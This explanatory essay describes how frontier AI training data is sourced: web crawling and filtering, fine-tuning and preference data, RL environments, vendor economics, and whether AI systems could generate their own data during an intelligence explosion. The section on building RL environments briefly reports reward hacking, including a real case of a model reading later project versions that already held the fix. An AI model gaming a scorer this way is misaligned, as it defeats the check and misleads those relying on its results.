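# Where frontier AI training data comes from, and whether AI systems could make it themselves

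## How models use data, and what a software-only acceleration assumes

Training data is what an AI model learns from: text, worked examples, judgements about which of two answers is better, and scored practice tasks. The AI laboratories that train the most capable language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, get much of this data from outside sources. They scrape text from the internet and buy examples and tasks from specialist vendors.

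Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to improve very fast inside a data centre, with little contact with the rest of the world. People disagree about whether such systems would run short of data. The answer depends on how models use data.

### The stages of training

The largest laboratories publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything about its own training, so its Olmo 3 family is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process down to the individual datasets. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is small compared with a frontier model, but as far as outsiders can tell, frontier models go through the same broad stages.

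Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The larger Olmo 3 model was pre-trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (units of text that are, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word). Roughly three quarters of this data came from ordinary web pages, and most of the rest came from academic papers and computer code.

Suppose one of those pages, on a gardening site, contains the sentence "Tomato seedlings need six hours of direct sunlight a day." The model receives the words up to "direct" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced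 the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already on the page, so laboratories can use text in enormous amounts. Learning to predict the text also teaches the model facts about tomatoes along with English grammar.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text. When given a question, it may well respond with more questions, as if continuing a list of exercises. Post-training, which includes all the later stages, trains the model to answer the question.

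The first step is supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes a similar recipe, defines it as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the same next-token penalty as before. For example, a prompt might ask how long a journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20. The response might say that 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours and the remaining time is thirty minutes, so the journey takes two and a half hours. The model learns to produce both the working and the answer. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.25 million of these examples.

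The next kind of data is ranked pairs of answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For example, if the prompt asks for an explanation of why leaves turn red for a ten-year-old, the rater picks an answer about a red colouring that the leaf makes in autumn over one that mentions anthocyanins without saying what they are. The laboratory trains a separate "reward model" to predict such choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

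Olmo 3 uses the newer method, and no person ranked the answers for its reasoning version. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the "chosen" answer from a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba's Qwen team and the "rejected" answer from a Qwen model about one fiftieth the size, assuming that the bigger model would usually do better. Further fine-tuning on the bigger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the same answers paired with the smaller model's made it better. So how useful a piece of data is depends on how the laboratory uses it and on what the model can already do.

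The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Here an item of data is a task plus a way of scoring attempts at it. A coding task might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and come with tests, such as checking that the function returns 4 when given 3, 9 and 4. The model writes several programs, and a computer runs each one against the tests. Under one scoring rule the Olmo 3 team tried, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The set of tests is a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without human judgement.

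Training then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If *r* is an attempt's score, its "advantage" is

*A* = *r* − (average score of the group).

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average score is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training makes the successful programs more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The Olmo 3 team discards such groups of attempts. For the smaller model, it also removed in advance any task that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts.

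A practice task becomes less useful for training as the model improves, much more so than a web page does, so a person or an AI system has to supply a harder one. Frontier laboratories also need tasks longer than writing a single function. For these they use RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or puzzles where a model takes many actions before it gets a score. They buy many of these environments from vendors. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of a person or an AI system working through a task.

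### Better software on the same chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI making itself smarter by improving its own algorithms. Its *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes this as happening ["without any new chips or data centres"]. Software-only acceleration is a broader term for AI systems speeding up AI research through better software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It becomes an explosion if each improvement helps bring about the next quickly enough that progress keeps accelerating.

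In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden present a simple model in which software progress depends on two inputs. These are cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that goes into designing better AI, and the computing power for testing ideas, which they hold constant. Once AI has automated the research, cognitive labour rises in proportion to the level of the software. Better software then provides more research labour, which improves the software further.

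Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because that many copies of AI systems can run in parallel. Nobody has reached that point. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but people were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. The same essay describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors, at a pace that depends on the supply of computing power or on how fast the systems find new efficiencies.

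Davidson and Houlden count data as part of "software", along with algorithms, fine-tuning and every other source of progress apart from added computing power. They therefore treat data as something that improves as research labour grows, rather than as a third input that could run short. This simplification may be harmless, but it assumes that more research effort can always yield better training data, even if the chips stay the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether that assumption holds.

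### Two senses of "internal"

An obvious reply is that the laboratory makes it internally, but the word covers two quite different arrangements.

In the first case, the laboratory's staff make the data. For example, an engineer records her screen while she finds the cause of a crashed training run, or a researcher writes out why he abandoned an experiment. No vendor is involved, and no data enters or leaves the company. But the knowledge still comes from people, who can supply it only at human speed.

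In the second, the laboratory's models and computers make the data by themselves. For example, a model invents a programming problem and writes tests for it, other copies of the model attempt it, and a computer runs the attempts and records which ones pass. Only this counts as "internal generation" in the strict sense, because the next round of learning needs no new input from people or the outside world. The model can still have learned from human text earlier, as every language model in use has.

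Only the strict sense fits the scenario. The supposed speed comes from research labour that multiplies while the human workforce does not, so a process that waits for employees to demonstrate each new skill would move at the employees' pace. Employees could help at the start. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson expects human experts to keep contributing data until fairly deep into the explosion, when AI systems have made them obsolete. After that, AI systems would have to produce the data without human help.

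Olmo 3 shows that even model-written data rarely meets the strict standard today. Between pre-training and post-training, the model trains on another 100 billion tokens, aimed mostly at mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues label more than 57 billion of those tokens synthetic, meaning that a model produced them. Much of this is human material in a new form. For example, one dataset consists of mathematical web pages that a model rewrote, and another of flashcards that a model made from Reddit posts. In the fine-tuning examples, some of the prompts came from real chatbot users. Two models from other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers, whereas a laboratory at the very front has no stronger outside model to use.

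The coding tasks come closer to a closed loop. For several of the datasets, models rewrote existing problems and produced solutions and test cases. The team then ran the tests and kept a problem only if its solution passed more than 80 per cent of them. This isn't a closed loop either, because the starting problems came from existing collections, but running the code showed whether it worked without a person having to check.

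Generating data internally also takes computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports that generating and filtering its synthetic data on one supercomputer took about 4.9 million GPU hours (a GPU is the kind of chip on which AI models run). By comparison, the Olmo 3 team trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,024 chips for 56 days, or about 1.4 million GPU hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the training chips were newer and faster and the synthetic data served more than one model. Even so, when the number of chips is fixed, every hour spent making data is an hour that researchers, human or artificial, can't use for experiments.

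### Quantity, quality and coverage

A lab can be short of data in different ways, and fixing one kind of shortage may not help with another. Davidson uses a division he credits to Herbie Bradley.

Data quantity means more data of a kind the lab already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.

Higher-quality data demonstrates the same skills better. A model learns more from an expert's careful step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem than from a sketchy one, and it can learn more from a harder coding task than from an easy one. Removing bad material also raises quality. In one illustration of their method, Ettinger and colleagues drop the worst 40 per cent of the web pages on a topic and repeat the best 5 per cent seven times.

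Data coverage concerns skills or facts that the existing data doesn't represent at all. Davidson's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory, and how to build a financial model in a spreadsheet when the earlier data showed only finished models. In the second case, a laboratory could have millions of finished spreadsheets but no record of how people decided what to put in them, and repeating the best pages seven times wouldn't supply one.

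The coverage of training data also matters for work done inside the data centre. There is plenty of code to learn from, as Forethought notes, but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth the effort. To replace AI researchers, an AI system would need that judgement before it needed any knowledge of factories.

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher interviewed in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, argues that data must keep coming from outside AI systems, because much of what AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run yet. Davidson argues instead that AI systems could make the missing data themselves or invent ways of learning that need far less of it, so shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

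## Text scraped from the internet

Most of the text in pre-training comes from web pages that people wrote for other people to read. A laboratory can collect the pages itself or start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been crawling the web since 2007. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl usually publishes a new archive every month or two, and the one from April 2024 holds 2.7 billion pages. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a dataset built from the archives, notes that they are free, even for commercial use. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, the archives supplied about 80 per cent of the tokens in the training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

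### From web pages to a corpus

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented how it turned 96 of these archives into an English training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* gives the amount of text left after each step:

| Step | Tokens left |
| --- | --- |
| Extracting the text and applying basic filters | about 36 trillion |
| Removing near-copies within each archive | 20 trillion |
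| Applying further quality filters | 15 trillion |
| Keeping only pages rated as educational (a separate dataset) | 1.3 trillion |

The amount of usable text on the web depends partly on extraction, which means pulling the readable text out of a page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Hugging Face suspected that they kept too many menus and other text outside the main content. For one archive from 2019, the ready-made files yielded about 254 billion tokens and a more careful extraction program yielded about 200 billion. The model trained on the smaller set did better. Better extraction can also recover more text. *AICC* (2025) describes a model-based extractor that kept 372 billion tokens, while another program kept 317 billion under identical filters.

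The basic filters remove adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English, and repetitive pages. *GneissWeb* (2025), which introduces a later dataset built on FineWeb, describes these filters.

De-duplication comes next, because the same article or legal notice can appear on thousands of sites. Hugging Face's program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words. It applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and keeps the smallest number from each function. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their runs, each of the 112 numbers matches with probability *s*. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

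1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

The chance of flagging two pages as duplicates is 77 per cent if they share three quarters of their runs of words, but only 5 per cent if they share half.

Hugging Face first removed copies across all the archives at once, working backwards from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them did hardly better than one trained on text with all the copies left in. In one archive from 2013, the 10% of the text that Hugging Face kept was worse training data than the 90% it removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Apparently the better pages had stayed online and turned up again in later crawls, so Hugging Face had deleted their older copies. Removing copies only within each archive worked better.

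For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead removed duplicates across the whole dataset, which cut it from 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion. They then used a quality classifier to decide which pages to repeat.

Some of the later quality filters are simple. One removes pages on which few lines end with punctuation, because these tend to be short lists or leftover buttons such as "Home" and "Sign up". The educational filter is more elaborate. Hugging Face had a language model rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and ran the classifier over the whole corpus. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92 per cent of the text.

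Developers then mix the web pages with other sources, such as code repositories and digitised books, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. Good sources are often small. In the Olmo 3 data, English Wikipedia and Wikibooks total 3.7 billion tokens, compared with 8.1 trillion for web pages. To choose the proportions, the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict test performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. The final mixture contains 4.5 trillion tokens of web text, about three copies of the available code, and more than four copies of a collection of mathematical web pages.

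### What laboratories disclose

Few developers publish this much. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of criteria. In 27 of them, the developer let people download the model but gave them little access to its training data or code. Of those 27 releases, 23 stated the size of the pre-training corpus, only five explained how the developer had acquired the text, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. The criteria are strict, and a partial answer scores zero. Still, some developers have become less specific. Meta's report on its first Llama model named each source and its share of the training data, while its report on Llama 3.1 gave only broad categories.

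Published training set sizes vary a lot. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, compared with 5.5 trillion for the larger Olmo 3 model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion for a model that inherited some of its parameters from a predecessor, so it also benefits from its predecessor's training text.

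The closed laboratories disclose even less. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature in 2024 that the company used public data, non-public data from partners, synthetic data and data from "AI trainers", but gave no amounts.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model's training set if they can estimate the computing power that went into it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI that they revised in 2024, do this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter per token. A common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

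*D* = √(20*C* / 6),

where *D* is the number of tokens and *C* the number of calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for *C* was about 5 × 10²⁵, which gives roughly 13 trillion tokens. But laboratories often train on more tokens per parameter than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same computing power would imply about 29 trillion tokens. These estimates are good enough to tell 10 trillion from 1,000 trillion, but they can't show where the text came from.

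### Why this text is hard to replace

The web contains an enormous number of first-hand reports on subjects that nobody at an AI laboratory would have thought to ask about. For example, a gardener might write on a forum, to help another gardener, that her tomatoes failed on a north-facing balcony and did well after she moved them. People wrote these reports over decades, at no cost to the laboratories.

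Paying people to type a similar amount of text would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, the same order of magnitude as the text in Common Crawl. The writers would also need something to write about that isn't already on the web, so many of them would first have to spend time doing or learning something new.

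Processing the existing text takes little compute by comparison. Hugging Face needed about 6,000 GPU hours to run its educational classifier over 15 trillion tokens, or about six hours on a thousand GPUs.

AI systems can easily produce as much text as the web contains. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was generating about 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. This volume doesn't show whether model-written text can teach a new model anything. Such text doesn't contain the result of a gardening experiment, for example, unless someone has done the experiment and given the model the result.

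### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the stock of public human text. They start from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion. Based on Common Crawl's archives, they estimate that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each value, they estimate about 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

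Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assume that a laboratory can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it after removing copies. They then raise the estimate because a model can learn from the same text more than once. This gives an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from Epoch AI of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

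The forecast also projects demand. The training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the forecast puts the web's growth at 10 per cent a year at most. It combines the historical trend in training sets with a projection based on how much computing power developers will be able to get. The median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole effective stock is 2028, and the likely range is 2026 to 2032. If laboratories use five times as many tokens per parameter as the usual rule suggests, the date comes about a year earlier.

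The estimate of the size of Google's index is a weak point in this calculation. The paper's method implies that the index has barely grown in a decade, which the paper describes as odd given that people keep making new pages. But demand for data grows so fast that even a large error would change the date the stock runs out by only a few years. If the stock were ten times bigger, it would last about 2.6 years longer, assuming demand keeps growing at its historical rate.

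Epoch AI's first analysis, *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Epoch AI had to revise that forecast because, by 2024, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked sources, which made much more of the web worth counting.

It is now late 2026, within the revised range, but outsiders can't tell whether the forecast is on course. The largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, so at 2.4-fold growth a year they would now have roughly 90 to 130 trillion. Qwen3 was about on that trend in 2025. Solar Open 2 is far below it, but neither Solar nor Olmo comes from one of the richest laboratories, which don't publish their figures. Growth could also have slowed for reasons other than scarcity. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, observers told Nature that the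 company was relying less on huge pre-training datasets and more on reinforcement learning. If other laboratories have done the same, the text will run out later than forecast, even if nobody finds more.

"Exhaustion" here means that one training run uses as many tokens as the effective stock contains. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect AI progress to stop at that point, because they think laboratories will probably find other kinds of data or learn to use less data.

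### Reading the same text again

Repetition explains how 510 trillion tokens of mostly poor text can become 300 trillion useful ones. Suppose a fifth of the raw stock is usable, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range. That leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learned about as much from four passes through a dataset as from the same quantity of new text, as Nature reports. Four passes would therefore make 100 trillion tokens worth nearly 400 trillion. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, this fourfold gain lasts

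log 4 / log 2.4 ≈ 1.6 years.

After about four passes, the benefit of repeating data falls off quickly. Muennighoff's results imply that repetition can make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size, and reaching the upper figure would take a very large number of passes. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five times. Under that cap, twenty passes through 100 trillion tokens would use as much computing power as one pass through 2,000 trillion, but the model would learn no more than it would from 500 trillion new tokens. At least three quarters of the computing power would be wasted, which matters a great deal if the supply of chips is fixed.

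Developers already get much of this gain by repeating their best material. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Solar Open 2's developers filtered their main corpus again to a much higher standard and trained on what remained for another trillion tokens. The 300 trillion figure already includes repetition, so a laboratory can't count on repeating data to increase it further.

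### Blocked crawlers, court cases and licences

Laboratories can't necessarily use all the text that exists. A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The Olmo 3 team obeyed these requests when collecting academic papers, but a crawler can ignore them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, studied the best and most heavily used web sources in three common datasets. The share of those sources' tokens covered by these restrictions rose from less than 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024, according to Nature. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

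Blocking mainly affects new text. Pages that Common Crawl saved in 2015 are still in its archives, but an AI lab that wants this year's journalism may have to pay for it.

Copyright could also affect the old text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and many other publishers and authors have brought similar cases. The companies argue that training on published work is "fair use", which American law allows without permission.

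Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that other authors might win if they could show that AI-written books were damaging the market for their own.

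Some owners sell access instead. In 2024 Google made a deal with the discussion site Reddit, and OpenAI made one with the newspaper publisher News Corp. These deals make text more expensive, but not scarce for companies that can afford them. Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most. Even at $3,000 a book, buying existing text is much easier for a laboratory than finding out something nobody has written down.

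OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data without exposing it, argues that AI hasn't run out of data. It estimates that AI systems have used less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data, and that most of the rest belongs to companies, governments and individuals. But that estimate includes all stored data, much of which would probably be of little use for training a language model.

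Villalobos and colleagues, who look only at text, estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. It would also mean using private messages, which are mostly of lower quality than web pages and belong to several competing companies. OpenMined's argument is stronger on coverage, because hospital records and laboratory measurements could contain facts that the public web doesn't, even if they add few tokens.

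The newest crawls also contain a growing amount of text written by AI models. Nobody can identify this text reliably, so Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT tends to overuse, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Small models trained on these newer crawls did no worse than those trained on older ones. But the web can now grow without people adding new observations at the same rate.

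### The public record of software

Most of the web consists of finished writing. Software is unusual because programmers also publish the steps they took to write it. They keep their code in repositories, which store every saved change (a "commit") along with its date and author. To propose a change to someone else's project, a programmer opens a "pull request", which others can comment on before anyone accepts it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on how gaps in training data lead to gaps in what models can do, counts 28 million public repositories, with more than a billion commits and 500 million accepted pull requests a year.

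For example, a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong date in New Zealand. A developer proposes a fix. A reviewer points out that the fix will fail when the clocks change, so the developer corrects it and adds a test for that day. The finished program contains only the corrected lines, but the repository also has the complaint, the first attempt, the reviewer's objection and the test. A model trained on all of this has examples of finding and fixing mistakes as well as correct code.

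The essay argues that language models became good at programming because of this wealth of data, and much less because the problems are orderly. This is plausible, but a computer can also run a program and check the result. Because programming has both advantages, models' success at it doesn't show how far they could get with only plentiful data or only checkable results.

The public record of scientific research is much less complete. A published paper gives the method that worked and the final measurements, but it seldom includes the designs the team rejected, the time lost to faulty equipment, or the arguments about whether the result was real. According to the essay, filling this gap would require researchers to record experiments as they happen or to build simulations of them.

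## Fine-tuning data bought from vendors or taken from users

When a laboratory wants data that isn't publicly available, it can pay people to produce it. Some companies recruit accountants, doctors, programmers and other specialists to create this data, then sell it. Laboratories also get post-training data from the people who use their products.

### What the vendors sell

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes a tax case that shows what specialists contribute. Surge AI, one of the larger vendors, created the case to test AI models, but a laboratory can train a model on the same kind of task.

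A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024. She asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. American owners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told Anna that both dates qualify. But it didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot of money if the sale fell through and finding another buyer took too long.

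A vendor could sell a laboratory several kinds of data based on this case:

- A rating. An accountant reads two answers and picks the one that mentions the deadline.
- An expert-written answer. The accountant writes the advice herself, and the laboratory uses it for supervised fine-tuning.
- A grading rubric, which is a list of what a good answer contains, with points for each item. It might give four points for saying that both dates qualify and three for the deadline. A model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers.
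- A trajectory. Software records the accountant as she opens Anna's files, notices when she moved out and looks up the rule.
- An RL environment. The laboratory gets Anna's files, the software for working with them and a way of scoring the result, so that a model can attempt the case many times.

Surge AI's full set has 50 environments with 1,789 files, or about 36 per environment. The agent has to work out which files matter.

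*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the vendors have software engineers build the environment and specialists in the field write the tasks, expected solutions and scoring rules. People still write most rubrics, although a few companies are trying to have models write them. Kourabi and Patel work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, and many of their figures are the firm's own estimates.

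### From crowd work to former bankers

AI developers used to hire large numbers of low-skilled workers to label or write short items, often for a few dollars an hour, according to *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025). Besiroglu and colleagues argue that models have now mastered the basics, so further progress needs specialists who spend months building tasks in their own field. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments made this way.

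Some of this work has moved far from crowd work. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that more than 100 former investment bankers were building financial models for OpenAI's "Project Mercury" at $150 an hour. They had worked at firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg obtained documents about the project and spoke to a person familiar with it.

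Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on building a financial model. Those who passed wrote a prompt in simple terms and built the matching model in Excel, such as one for a restructuring or an initial public offering. They had to follow industry conventions, down to margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer sent back comments, and the banker fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI didn't comment on these details, but confirmed that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay experts who help improve its AI models.

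Each banker was expected to deliver one model a week, so 100 of them would make about 5,000 a year. If each model took ten hours, it would cost $1,500 in wages, and a year's output would cost less than $8 million. That is little money for a company like OpenAI, but 5,000 examples is also little data compared with the text on the web.

The project addresses a gap in coverage that Davidson gives as an example, the lack of records of how people build financial models. Its prompts, first versions, reviewers' comments and corrected versions provide at least part of that record. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention whether OpenAI also recorded the bankers' steps as they worked.

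Some data work still goes to people without specialist training. The vendor micro1 pays hundreds of them to film themselves handling everyday objects at home, according to Inc. Russia. Developers use the footage to train robots.

### Building an RL environment

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about how companies make and use RL environments. The interviewees worked at environment vendors, newer AI developers and frontier laboratories. Nine spoke with Barber and Denain, and nine answered in writing.

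One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Airbnb where a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The details below about how such an environment could go wrong are illustrations.

The vendor first chooses a task. Laboratories want tasks that are valuable to customers and that someone can score. Finding the cheapest rental, for example, is easy to score because there is one correct listing. Much of the recent growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records or making slides from a brief.

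Next, developers rebuild the software. A real website changes from day to day and may block AI agents, so a laboratory can't easily repeat the same task on it thousands of times. The developers copy the site's pages and buttons and fill them with invented listings. They often deliver it as a "container", a package with everything the program needs to run, so the laboratory can start many identical copies. The rebuilt site has to behave like the original, but one researcher complained that many vendors have AI write a quick, buggy website that is useless for training.

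The next part is the scorer, which in the rental example compares the model's answer with the cheapest listing in the database. Programming tasks usually come with tests, but many programs can pass the same tests, and some are much better engineered than others. For Anna's tax case, a model would have to grade the advice against a rubric.

The vendor then looks for loopholes that would let a model get a high score without doing the task as intended, which is called "reward hacking". For example, if the developers entered the invented listings in order of price, with the cheapest always first in the page's code, the model could learn to pick the first listing without comparing anything. The developers would have to shuffle the listings and test again. In a real case, a model working on a programming task looked at later versions of the project, which already contained the fix. One founder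 told Barber and Denain that finding and closing these loopholes takes many rounds.

Finally, the vendor sets the difficulty, so that the model neither always passes nor always fails. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so one founder recommends having a second person solve it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

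1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This is only 15 per cent for eight attempts, but 73 per cent for 64 and 92 per cent for 128. A hard task can therefore be useful for training, but it takes much more computing power. Once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the laboratory may drop the task and need a harder one. In the rental example, the developers could add cleaning fees and minimum stays, so that the lowest nightly price no longer gives the cheapest trip.

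Programming environments need less of this work, because programmers have already published many problems with their solutions. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, starts with 450,000 pull requests. A filter keeps those that describe a problem clearly, change more than one file and include tests. A model then writes the instructions for installing each project. A program runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5 per cent of the original pull requests.

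Another method, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code and keeps those that make at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel expect frontier laboratories combine the two methods. They also believe companies are buying failed start-ups for their private code, which other developers can't use to make tasks.

### Prices and revenue

Most people who gave a price in Barber and Denain's study said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 programming tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. Buying that many tasks from vendors at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $5 million and $49 million.

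A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. With 300 tasks, the simple website adds about $67 to the cost of each, and the Slack copy adds $1,000. The laboratory can also reuse the copy for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost only several million dollars in total at $20,000 each. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a laboratory pays four or five times as much to be the only customer.

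Most vendors are private companies, so their revenue is known mainly from leaks, estimates and their own announcements. Some of the best figures are for Mercor, which started as a recruitment company. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91 per cent of it came from developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models.

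Mercor's chief executive has given a higher figure, an annual "run rate" of $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would imply about $167 million in June, against an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Both figures can be right if revenue was growing fast, but the company hasn't earned $2 billion in a year.

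Innodata is publicly traded, so it has to publish accounts. International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026) reports its latest quarterly results. For Scale AI, once the best-known vendor, SemiAnalysis gives one figure for 2024, and a Bloomberg report cited in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* gives another.

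| Vendor | Revenue | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Press report, cited by Zhu and Kang |
| Scale AI | more than $1.4 billion in 2024 | Analysts' estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI | close to $1 billion a year, early 2026 | Analysts' estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Press report on a company document, 茄子 |
| Mercor | $2 billion run rate, mid-2026 | Company statement, Outlook Business |
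| Handshake | $1 billion run rate, 2026 | Press report, Inc. Russia |
| micro1 | $500 million run rate, August 2026 | Press report, Inc. Russia |
| Innodata | $90.1 million, first quarter of 2026 | Company accounts, International Business Times Australia |

Much of this money goes to the people who do the work. Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue, or more than $4 million a day. An estimate of laboratories' spending should still count the full amount, because the laboratories pay the contractors' share too.

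### Data compared with computing power

Outsiders know very little about what each laboratory spends on data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues looked for estimates of every major input to AI research for *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and found hardly any for data. They suggest building partial estimates from the revenue of vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

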